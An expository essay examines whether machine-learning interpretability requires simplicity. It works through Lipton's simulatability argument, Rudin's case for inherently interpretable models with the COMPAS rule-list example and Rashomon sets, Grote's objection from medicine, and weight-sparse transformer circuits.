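# Whether interpretability requires simplicity, and what that asks of explanation methods

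## Lipton's argument and the senses of interpretability behind it

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained system arrives at its outputs, or why it gave one output and not another. Demand for it has grown as lenders, hospitals and courts have adopted such systems. Many researchers connect interpretability with simplicity, since a list of five rules seems easier to understand than a program containing billions of numbers. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton made an argument from this impression in a 2016 workshop paper, and it appears almost unchanged in the revised version, Lipton (2018), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The argument takes up only a paragraph or two and concerns one strict meaning of interpretability among several.

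The systems that prompt most of the worry are neural networks. A neural network turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers by passing them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and usually applies a fixed function to the total, for instance replacing any negative total with zero. For a network with inputs $x_i$, one layer of hidden units $h_j$ and a single output $y$, the whole calculation is

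$$h_j = g\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad y = \sum_j v_j h_j + c.$$

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A training procedure starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A large language model works the same way, with billions of parameters. Its output is the probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

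Here, "model" means the trained system with its parameters fixed. An explanation is a description meant to help a person understand the model or one of its outputs. It might be a sentence, a heat map over an image, a few rules or, at the extreme, a printout of every parameter. The distinction matters because an explanation can misdescribe its model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

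### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that interpretability requires simplicity could mean that the model must be simple, that its behaviour must be simple to describe, or that the explanation must be simple. One of these conditions can easily be met without the others.

A model can be large while its behaviour is simple to describe. For example, a linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has 10,000 inputs and every weight equals 1/10,000, its list of parameters is long, and working out a prediction by hand would take hours. But "it returns the average of its inputs" is a short and completely faithful explanation of what the model does.

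Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application, and the bank's letter gives the reason as "income too low". The letter is simple, though the network and its behaviour across all applicants may not be. If forty other inputs also lowered the score, the letter has left them out, and the applicant has no way of knowing.

The link from simplicity to interpretability is tighter, at least in theory, because a small model is itself a short description of its behaviour. But a short description can still be hard to understand. A brief formula applied to its own output thousands of times can produce results that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.

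Lipton's argument concerns the simplicity of the model. It does not directly support the claims about behaviour and explanation, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

### What "simple" could measure

The most obvious measure is total size, such as the number of parameters in a network or of nodes in a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction). Another is the number of steps that one prediction takes. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, made this measure precise by instrumenting ordinary prediction code to count each arithmetic and true-or-false operation as it ran. In one of their trees, an input that goes through five branchings takes 17 operations, and one that goes through ten takes 32. Each branching takes three operations (fetch a value, check whether the path has ended,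 make the comparison), with two more at the end. The same tree is therefore simpler for some inputs than for others, a difference that its node count doesn't show.

Statisticians often measure a model's simplicity by counting the features it uses. A sparse linear model has non-zero weights on only a few of the available inputs. The lasso, a standard fitting method, produces such models by penalising large weights until many of them reach exactly zero. On this measure, a model that uses 12 of 10,000 features is simple, even if someone had to collect all 10,000.

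Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. Unlike size, it is lower when the thing described is regular. The averaging model above has 10,000 parameters but a tiny description length, since one short rule generates them all. An 8-billion-parameter network with no such regularity, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes 128 billion bits. A refinement called two-part description length counts the bits for the explanation and the bits for its remaining errors separately.

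It is hard to decide what this measure should describe. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into pieces, looking for pieces so specialised that only a few matter on any one input. They note that one can seek a short description of a network's activations (the intermediate numbers it produces), of the parameters it relies on for a given input, or of the computation that leads from input to output. They think understanding requires the last of these, but their method minimises the description length of the parameters as a stand-in. They say they have no principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a computation is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also uses stand-ins. It gives higher prior probability, and so shorter codes, to representations that are sparse, low-dimensional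 or hierarchical, because people expect to find these interpretable. The paper treats that expectation as a conjecture, and none of its formal results depend on it.

The remaining measure is ease for a given reader. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, describes a school of thought that defines interpretable models as simple and ties simplicity to how little cognitive strain they put on the interpreter. Ease is perhaps what everyone wants, but it is the hardest measure to specify in advance because it varies with the reader's training and with what the reader already treats as a single familiar chunk. Researchers have tried to approximate it from properties of the text. Slack and colleagues mention McCabe's cyclomatic complexity (1976), which counts the independent paths through a program. They also mention work by Lage and colleagues, who scored rule sets on their length,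 the number of intermediate concepts they define and how often a condition recurs.

A person could accept one of these measures and reject the rest. The averaging model is complex by size, number of steps and number of features used, but simple by description length and to any reader who knows what an average is. Whether "interpretable models are simple" is true of it therefore depends on the measure of simplicity.

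### The argument from simulatability

Lipton divides approaches to interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model after training. Transparency then applies at the level of the whole model (simulatability), of its individual parts (decomposability) or of the training procedure (algorithmic transparency). The argument for simplicity belongs to simulatability. In the strictest sense, he writes, a model is transparent "if a person can contemplate the entire model at once". Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

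1. To understand a model fully, a person must take in the whole of it.
2. Taking in the whole of it means being able to start from the input data and the parameters and step, in reasonable time, through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
3. Human cognition has a limited capacity. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude.
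4. So there is a limit on how large or laborious a model can be and still be interpretable in this sense. An interpretable model, in this sense, is a simple one.

Lipton presents his opening premise as a definition. He writes that a model "might be called" transparent on these terms, and that this definition "suggests" an interpretable model is a simple model. He derives simplicity from simulatability rather than asserting that interpretability in general requires it, and much of the rest of the paper goes against that broader claim. Someone who thinks a person can fully understand a thing without holding all of it in mind can accept the derivation but reject the definition, or at least deny that it covers the whole subject.

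The meaning shifts slightly between premises 1 and 2. Contemplating a whole model at once sounds like comprehending it, but a person can step through its calculations without comprehending much. Slack and colleagues built worksheets that walked people through small networks one multiplication at a time and required only arithmetic. Participants did better than chance at arriving at the network's output, but no better than chance at saying how the output would change if one input changed. So the ability to step through a model looks more like a necessary condition for understanding it fully than like the understanding itself. This doesn't weaken the argument, which needs only the necessary condition to establish a limit on size. But a model could pass Lipton's test and still confuse the person who stepped through it.

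The argument depends most on premise 3. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human capacity keep an opponent from stretching the term very far. One reader may have ten or even a thousand times the patience of another, but nobody has a billion times as much.

Lipton then notes that a large model may take little computation to run. A decision tree may have many nodes, but each prediction follows only one path from the root to a leaf. He therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation per prediction. Under either subtype, simulatability depends on how big the model is, whatever its family. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough dimensions, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep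 tree could each be less transparent than a compact neural network.

That conclusion went against the field's habit, which partly persists, of calling models either interpretable or uninterpretable. Lipton himself slips back towards this habit a year after the workshop paper. He asks whether a linear model is interpretable and answers yes in the sense that it is simple, maybe in the sense that it can come with verbal explanations, and decidedly not in the sense that it explains which dynamics in the world it depends on. The "yes" must assume a linear model of modest size. He adds that the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker.

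### How long the arithmetic takes

Suppose a person performs one operation a second, without rest or error, where an operation is either a yes-or-no test or a multiplication whose product is added to a running total.

| Model | Parts in all | Operations per prediction | Time to go through every part | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced decision tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 tests | 20 | about 12 days | 20 seconds |
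| Linear model | 10,000 weights | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units, 1 output | 55 weights | 55 | 55 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Language model | 8 billion parameters | about 8 billion per token | about 250 years | about 250 years |

The tree has $2^{20}-1$ tests because each level doubles the number of nodes. The network has $10 \times 5 = 50$ weights into its hidden layer and 5 out of it; counting the biases and the fixed function in each hidden unit would add about 11 seconds. For the language model, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models (2020)* gives the standard estimate of about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables, plus a term that grows with the length of the text but is comparatively small unless the text is very long. The factor of two comes from counting multiplications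 and additions separately. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models (2026)* still uses the same accounting. A person would need about 250 years to work through the first token and 25,000 years for a hundred-token answer.

The two subtypes rank only the tree differently. It is the most transparent model in the table by computation per prediction, but by total size it is less transparent than every model except the language model. For the other three models, the two measures match because a prediction uses every weight once. The small neural network is more transparent than the linear model on both measures, by a factor of about 180. People who rank linear models above neural networks for interpretability are usually comparing a small linear model with a large network.

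The table also shows how widely readings of "reasonable" can vary. If the strictest reader allows a minute and the most generous allows 10,000 minutes, about a week without sleep, the ceiling lies somewhere between 60 and 600,000 operations. The 55-weight network passes by any of these standards, while whether the 10,000-weight linear model counts as transparent depends on the reader. The full tree narrowly fails even the most generous test. The language model exceeds the generous ceiling by a factor of more than ten thousand, so no plausible disagreement about how much time is reasonable would make it transparent. Premise 3 is safe in the sense that every large modern network is far past the boundary, even though the boundary is vague.

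One operation a second is also a generous estimate of a person's speed. In the study by Slack and colleagues, whose networks had hidden layers of three units, some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a single simulation. Those who got the largest networks consistently failed at the combined task of running the model and predicting the effect of a small change, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. They caution that they could not separate the effect of the operation count from the effect of facing a neural network, because no tree or linear model in the study required that many operations. If that figure is roughly right, the real limit is close to the strict end of the range, and a person could not realistically simulate the 10,000-weight linear model.

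Some later work reflects this point. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope (2026)*, a benchmark of models commonly called interpretable, keeps Lipton's division of transparency and limits the depth of decision trees rather than counting every tree as simulatable. A depth limit of five, for example, would allow at most 31 tests in the whole tree and five per prediction, which would satisfy both subtypes of simulatability.

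### What people want it for

Most people who ask for interpretability are not asking to step through a model by hand. Lipton examines the reasons they give, including that they need interpretability to trust a model. He replies that if trust means confidence that the model performs well, a demonstrably accurate model already deserves it, and interpretability is unnecessary. If trust means willingness to hand over control, people may care as much about which cases the model gets wrong as about how many.

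Others hope to find causes, as when a regression shows an association between smoking and lung cancer that scientists can then test. Others worry that a model will fail once conditions change. Lipton's example is credit scoring. FICO uses logistic regressions (linear models whose output is converted to a probability) and cites interpretability as a reason for choosing them. Its scores depend on quantities such as the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. This may make the scores worse at predicting who repays. People also ask for interpretability to check for discrimination, which accuracy figures do little to rule out, or to get more information from a model, such as a list of similar past patients.

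None of these obviously calls for simulatability, but Slack and colleagues offer a case that does. A defence lawyer whose client has received a high score from a risk-assessment model may want to run the model by hand, to check that the score was calculated correctly and then to argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were different.

Lipton's 2017 paper takes its title from a claim he kept hearing at conferences, that doctors will not accept a bare prediction from a neural network. He complains that hardly any of the machine-learning researchers who repeat it have asked doctors what they would accept. Until somebody does, it is hard to tell whether doctors need a small model, a set of meaningful measurements or a well-chosen comparison with earlier cases. Those needs correspond to different senses of interpretability, which differ in what they require to be simple.

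### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree node that corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, one might read each weight as the strength of association between its feature and the outcome.

Decomposability requires each part to be simple on its own, but the whole can be any size. The tree with a million tests is decomposable if every test is as easy to understand as the one about blood pressure, even though a person would need at least 12 days to work through them all. The 55-weight network is simulatable but may well not be decomposable, because a hidden unit that mixes ten inputs in odd proportions need not correspond to anything a person has a word for.

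An interpretable model needs meaningful inputs, and even a linear model can fail this requirement. Engineers often improve linear models by feeding them elaborate combinations of the raw measurements, and anonymised data may have no column names. Lipton cites work he did with Kale and Wetzel on medical time series, in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only with heavily hand-engineered features. Those features made the inputs hard to read, although the models kept their simple form. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs are meaningful.

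He also warns against taking the apparent meaning of a weight at face value. In a linear model that predicts who will catch flu, he notes, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 frail people, of whom 800 get the vaccine, and 1,000 robust people, of whom 200 do. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, from 40% to 20% among the frail and from 4% to 2% among the robust. Then 164 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 112 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A least-squares linear model whose only feature is vaccination gives it a weight of +0.052, as though the vaccine caused flu. Adding a feature for frailty changes the weight to −0.11.

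Both weights are correct answers to slightly different questions. But a reader who takes "strength of association" to be a fact about the vaccine will draw opposite conclusions from the two models, and the misleading model is the one with fewer features, which a statistician would call simpler. That a weight seems to mean something doesn't guarantee that the reader will interpret it correctly.

### Algorithmic transparency

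A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand how it behaves. They largely understand training for linear models, because they know the shape of the error surface, which records how wrong the model is at each setting of its weights, and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen. Lipton suggests this could give some confidence in a system that must retrain itself on new data without supervision. In his account, deep learning's training methods work impressively well, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

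Algorithmic transparency requires the training problem to be simple, or at least mathematically tractable, whatever the size of the trained model. A linear model with 10,000 weights can have it, given the usual conditions on the data or a suitable penalty on the weights, even though the model does poorly on simulatability because running it by hand would be tedious. The 55-weight network does well on simulatability but lacks algorithmic transparency. Its five hidden units, each with its own weights, can be arranged in 120 ways without changing any output, so the best solution cannot be unique. This is harmless, but training may also settle on solutions that behave differently depending on where it started, which is a more serious problem.

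Later papers use Lipton's terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This definition covers the trained model but not how it was trained, so any network with public parameters would come close to qualifying. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* uses "simulatability" for how well an AI agent reproduces a classifier's predictions when given an explanation. The best type of explanation raised the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 7.9 points. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a property of explanations, and the reader is a machine. Explanations of a classifier of any size could score well, so the score cannot test Lipton's claim that a transparent model must be simple.

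### Post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from a trained model that need not reveal how the model works. Lipton includes verbal accounts, visualisations, descriptions of what the model responds to near a particular input, and explanations by example, such as that the model classifies a tumour as malignant because its internal representation of the tumour resembles those of certain other tumours. He remarks that if humans are interpretable at all, they are interpretable in this way. A person can give reasons for a decision, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton develops this point in 2017, arguing that people are not transparent, do not rely on a small number of parameters, and cannot be taken apart into meaningful pieces, yet he thinks it defies common sense to conclude that they cannot explain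 what they do.

Post-hoc explanation does not require a simple model, so one can keep an accurate, opaque model and interpret it afterwards without giving up predictive performance. If anything has to be simple, it is the explanation, and that requirement comes from the reader's needs rather than from the definition. For example, to explain one output of a complicated model, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues fits a separate sparse linear model to the complicated model's behaviour in a small region around the corresponding input. The person reads the sparse model, so the explanation, rather than the original model, has to be simulatable.

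A local explanation is short partly because it covers little of the model's behaviour. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. It is valid only for that image, and Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. A linear model's weights, by contrast, apply to every input.

It also isn't clear what would make a post-hoc explanation correct, and the two versions of the paper differ most on this question, while their passages on simulatability are nearly identical. The 2018 text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that the literature has "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer, and that work on visualisation also lacks a rigorous standard of correctness. It also criticises the local linear method. Researchers mostly apply this method to models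 whose gradient they could compute directly, so it's unclear what they get from it beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the result may depend heavily on how they divide the image into regions. The 2018 text drops the earlier version's discussion of the European Union's right to explanation, including a complaint that published work had little to offer people who want to contest a decision.

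In both versions, Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead, particularly when they are optimised to placate subjective demands. Krening and colleagues trained one system to choose actions in a game and another to explain those actions in words, using explanations from human players as the training target. Nothing in that procedure ties the words to the first system's reasons, however plausible they sound. Lipton compares this with hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have shown that attributing a decision to "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial or gender discrimination. Such reasons are short and easy to accept even when they are false, so neither quality is evidence that an explanation is true.

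Lipton recommends that anyone who claims transparency say which kind they mean. They can then demonstrate it directly, for example by counting the operations or proving that training converges. Anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation, he says, should state its goal and provide evidence that it meets that goal.

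## The view that the model itself should be simple

Lipton allows for post-hoc explanations, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on them at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models that need a second, simpler model to explain them.

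### Why the second model is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" more narrowly than Lipton does, to mean a separate model that imitates most of the behaviour of the original. If such an explanation matched the original on every input, it would equal the original and could replace it, which means the original was interpretable all along. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some inputs, and a person reading it usually can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them. For example, if a model assesses defendants and its explanation agrees with it 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one defendant in ten.

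An explanation can also match a model's outputs fairly well but misdescribe how the model reaches them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, an explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still be wrong about the model. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to a commercial risk score and concluded that the score depended on race. Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, a saliency map for why a photo shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it shows a transverse flute. Both maps show which parts of the photo the network uses, but not how it uses them.

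The argument is strong against approximations offered as reasons for individual decisions, but weaker as an argument for building small models. Rudin would have to say that the averaging model was interpretable from the start, despite its 10,000 weights, because one short sentence can replace it. That is a fair answer, but it makes interpretability depend on whether a short equivalent description exists, which nobody can determine from the number of parameters. The argument does not rule out that some large networks have one. A model built to be simple already comes with such a description, so nobody has to search for it or check that it is equivalent.

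Rudin doesn't object to approximations as such. She would call them summaries of predictions, or trends, and drop the word "explanation".

### Three rules and a commercial score

Her main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Computing it takes more than 130 factors. Against it she sets a rule list that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences:

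1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports, the two have similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives.

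The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it from the data. Among all possible rule lists $f$, CORELS finds the one that minimises

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified by } f \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Problems like this are computationally hard in the worst case, since there are far too many lists to check one by one, but CORELS solved this one to proven optimality in under a minute. The proof is useful because when an older method returns a poor rule list, it's hard to know whether rule lists are too weak for the problem or the search missed a good one.

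A short list also reduces clerical errors because there are fewer entries to mistype. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries on a survey with over 130 factors, more than half of the surveys will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the figure is about 73% for 130 entries and about 3% for three. Judges can also see what a short list leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many of them don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which they are supposed to weigh separately. A defence lawyer could also see that the rule list treats men and women of the same age differently, and object.

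The example is weak evidence about simplicity because, as Rudin herself notes, COMPAS is a black box through its owner's secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The example shows that a court gains little accuracy by paying for a secret score with many inputs, but it does not compare a simple model with one too complicated to follow. Rudin has better evidence from studies that tried many methods on many definitions of reoffending and types of crime, in which interpretable methods were about as accurate as standard machine learning.

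### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, though many people assume they are. She reproduces a chart from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. She points out that the chart is not based on data and that neither axis has units.

Rudin's counterexamples come from structured data, in tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or debt. In a project to predict electrical failures under the streets of New York, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpretable models helped her find errors in the data, and reprocessing the data raised accuracy by much more. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Her group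 instead entered an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately to a total. It won one of the contest's prizes, and she reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data.

Rudin acknowledges that an interpretable model takes more work to build. Someone has to decide what interpretability means in the domain, construct meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem. She thinks that for decisions about liberty or health, the harm from a flawed model would outweigh this extra effort. She also suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require the seller of a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform. The milder rule seems to me the natural test of her claim, since it would produce a comparison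 between the two in every field where someone sells a black box.

### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

That simple models have often kept pace with complex ones could be luck, or a sign that the processes behind the data are simple. Rudin prefers a technical reason, which she developed with two colleagues. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that a finite dataset usually admits many different models of about equal accuracy. He named the effect after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models $F$, the Rashomon set is

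$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon \,\},$$

where $L(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the training data, $f_{\text{best}}$ is the model in $F$ with the lowest loss, and $\epsilon$ is the shortfall one is willing to accept. If the loss is the error rate, the best model errs on 30% of cases and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, then the set contains every model that errs on at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in $F$ that belong to the set.

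Intuitively, a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. Suppose the complex class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and the simple class is a random sample from it. A sample of 526 has only about a 0.5% chance of missing all 1,000 good models. Semenova and colleagues give 526 as the size at which their full guarantee, which also allows for unlucky training data, holds with 99% probability. If only one model in a thousand is good, the simple class needs 5,156 members for the same guarantee. They concede that the example is artificial, because nobody picks simple models at random. Rule lists, for instance, might all be similar to one another and far from any accurate model in the complex class.

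Their more realistic argument replaces the random draw with two assumptions:

- **Approximation.** For every good complex model there is a simple model within some small distance $\delta$ of it.
- **Smoothness.** Models that are close together have similar losses. More exactly, the losses of two models differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them, for some constant $K$.

The first assumption implies that the best complex model, $f_{\text{best}}$, has a simple neighbour $g$ within distance $\delta$. The second implies that $L(g) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + K\delta$, so $g$ belongs to the Rashomon set if $K\delta \le \epsilon$.

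That derivation does not depend on the size of the set, but size affects how many simple models the set contains. If the set has room for many complex models that lie more than $2\delta$ apart, with some space around each, then each has its own simple neighbour, because no model can be within $\delta$ of two others that are more than $2\delta$ apart. A large set therefore contains many simple models, which makes one easier to find and gives a doctor or judge some choice. But the existence of even one depends on the approximation assumption, which is close to what a sceptic would deny.

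The view that the model itself should be simple is more demanding when there are more inputs. Decision trees, for example, are piecewise constant, which means they divide the space of inputs into regions and give one answer in each. Semenova and colleagues include an approximation result for such functions, in which the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of regions and $d$ the number of inputs. Halving the guaranteed error takes twice as many regions with one input and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many with ten. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data often require fewer regions. Still, a tree with thousands of regions would not be simple to a reader, even if it is simple in the sense the theorems need, which is that it belongs to a smaller or less flexible class.

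The researchers acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, but suggest that if several quite different algorithms reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large and a simple model is worth searching for. In all 52 public datasets they examined, as they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials, the best model's error on the training data at first fell, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio shrank. This supports Rudin's argument, which is about ordinary tables of data.

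*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why sets of almost equally accurate models are often large in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. Noisier data, combined with the way practitioners usually train models, leads to larger Rashomon ratios. Whether someone will be arrested in the next two years depends on many things that aren't in their records, so even the best model makes many errors and many others do nearly as well. This gives less reason to expect a simple model to match the best one when the inputs almost determine the answer, such as in recognising a bird or closing a bracket.

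A simple model can also predict better when conditions change. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare a linear model with a flexible one that has learned the same linear part plus a nonlinear rule, such as an interaction between two test results at one hospital. Suppose the interaction has the same shape at a second hospital but only a fraction $a$ of the strength. The linear model omits the interaction, which adds a squared error proportional to $a^2$, while the flexible model overstates it, which adds one proportional to $(1-a)^2$. The linear model therefore predicts better when $a$ is below one half, and the flexible model predicts better when $a$ is above it. Lin and colleagues note that work on Rashomon sets does not show that the simplest model is always best in a new environment. Their result concerns linearity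 rather than size, so a linear model with 10,000 weights could have this advantage and still be far too long to read.

### The objection from medicine

Medicine is one of the fields Rudin has in mind, but many medical applications involve images, where single pixels mean nothing and short rules about them are useless. The philosopher Thomas Grote defends her general approach but doubts its strictest version. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), he distinguishes "strong" interpretability by design, which uses simple model architectures, from a "moderate" kind, which combines deep learning with interpretable components. He thinks that the strong kind may not be feasible in clinical work and that the moderate kind does considerably better.

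He argues that opacity causes two main problems for clinicians. First, it hides the reasons a model may fail outside the data it learned from. He cites a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that many networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Second, opacity leaves a doctor who disagrees with a model with no way to decide which of them is right. A small model would help with both problems, but some models doctors might want, such as those that predict kidney failure from health records, perform better because they use more relevant predictors than a person can combine.

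Rudin can reply that she never equates interpretability with a small model. She says that interpretability has to be defined separately for each domain, and that sparsity is useful in some domains but not in others, and makes no sense for single pixels. For images she recommends prototype networks, which her group developed. These are deep networks with an added final layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its prediction on the weighted similarities. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. According to Rudin, these networks have been about as accurate as the deep networks they were based on. Grote's own example of the moderate kind is a similar network, which examines mammograms by comparing cases as a radiologist would.

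So the two largely agree, but the requirement of simplicity now applies only to the part of the model that supplies the reasons, not to the whole model. In a prototype network, the last step is simple enough for a reader to follow, but the layers that determine what counts as similar are still a deep network. If the network matches two patches of tissue because the same machine produced both images, the reader sees a confident match but not the reason for it. Such a network fails Lipton's test of simulatability by a wide margin.

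Others object that medicine doesn't need interpretability. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show they work, and on this view, which Grote calls reliabilism, accurate models should be judged the same way. Grote answers that evidence of a model's accuracy generalizes less well than evidence from a drug trial, because a new camera, a different way of labelling data or a different mix of patients can invalidate it. But he grants that transparency is strictly neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in a new hospital. He defends interpretable models on practical grounds. In medicine, where datasets are small and misleading cues are common, people need to see what a model relies on because they can't test every condition it will encounter.

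### Language models with most of their weights removed

Nobody knows how to write a short rule list that produces fluent text, so applying this approach to language models requires making a large network simpler in some other way. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to do this by removing connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers between them process each token separately.

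After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This leaves each unit with few connections and discourages the network from spreading one concept across many units.

To measure the result, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could reach a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% on the right answer) with every other unit frozen at its average value. When sparse and ordinary dense models performed equally well on code overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Performance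 on a task fell sharply when the researchers removed its circuit and kept the rest of the network.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts next.

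A second circuit, which decides whether a nested list needs two closing brackets, better shows how such an understanding can help predict a model's failures. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the failure was surprising, predicting it correctly was a harder test of the explanation than sounding plausible.

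The model as a whole is still not simple. The method keeps its benefits up to tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a person working through 10 million operations at one a second would need nearly four months. Sparsity makes some of the model's behaviours simple to trace, one at a time. The researchers chose their three worked examples for apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. Even so, the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. They also say that their circuits are not fully faithful. It is much harder for the circuits to pass a stricter test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant units with any values they take during training, instead of their averages.

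Sparse networks clearly show the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that Rudin disputes for tabular data. For a network of a given total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both, so the trade-off is not absolute, but a larger network needs more computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports the same ceiling of tens of millions of non-zero weights and the same heavy use of computation.

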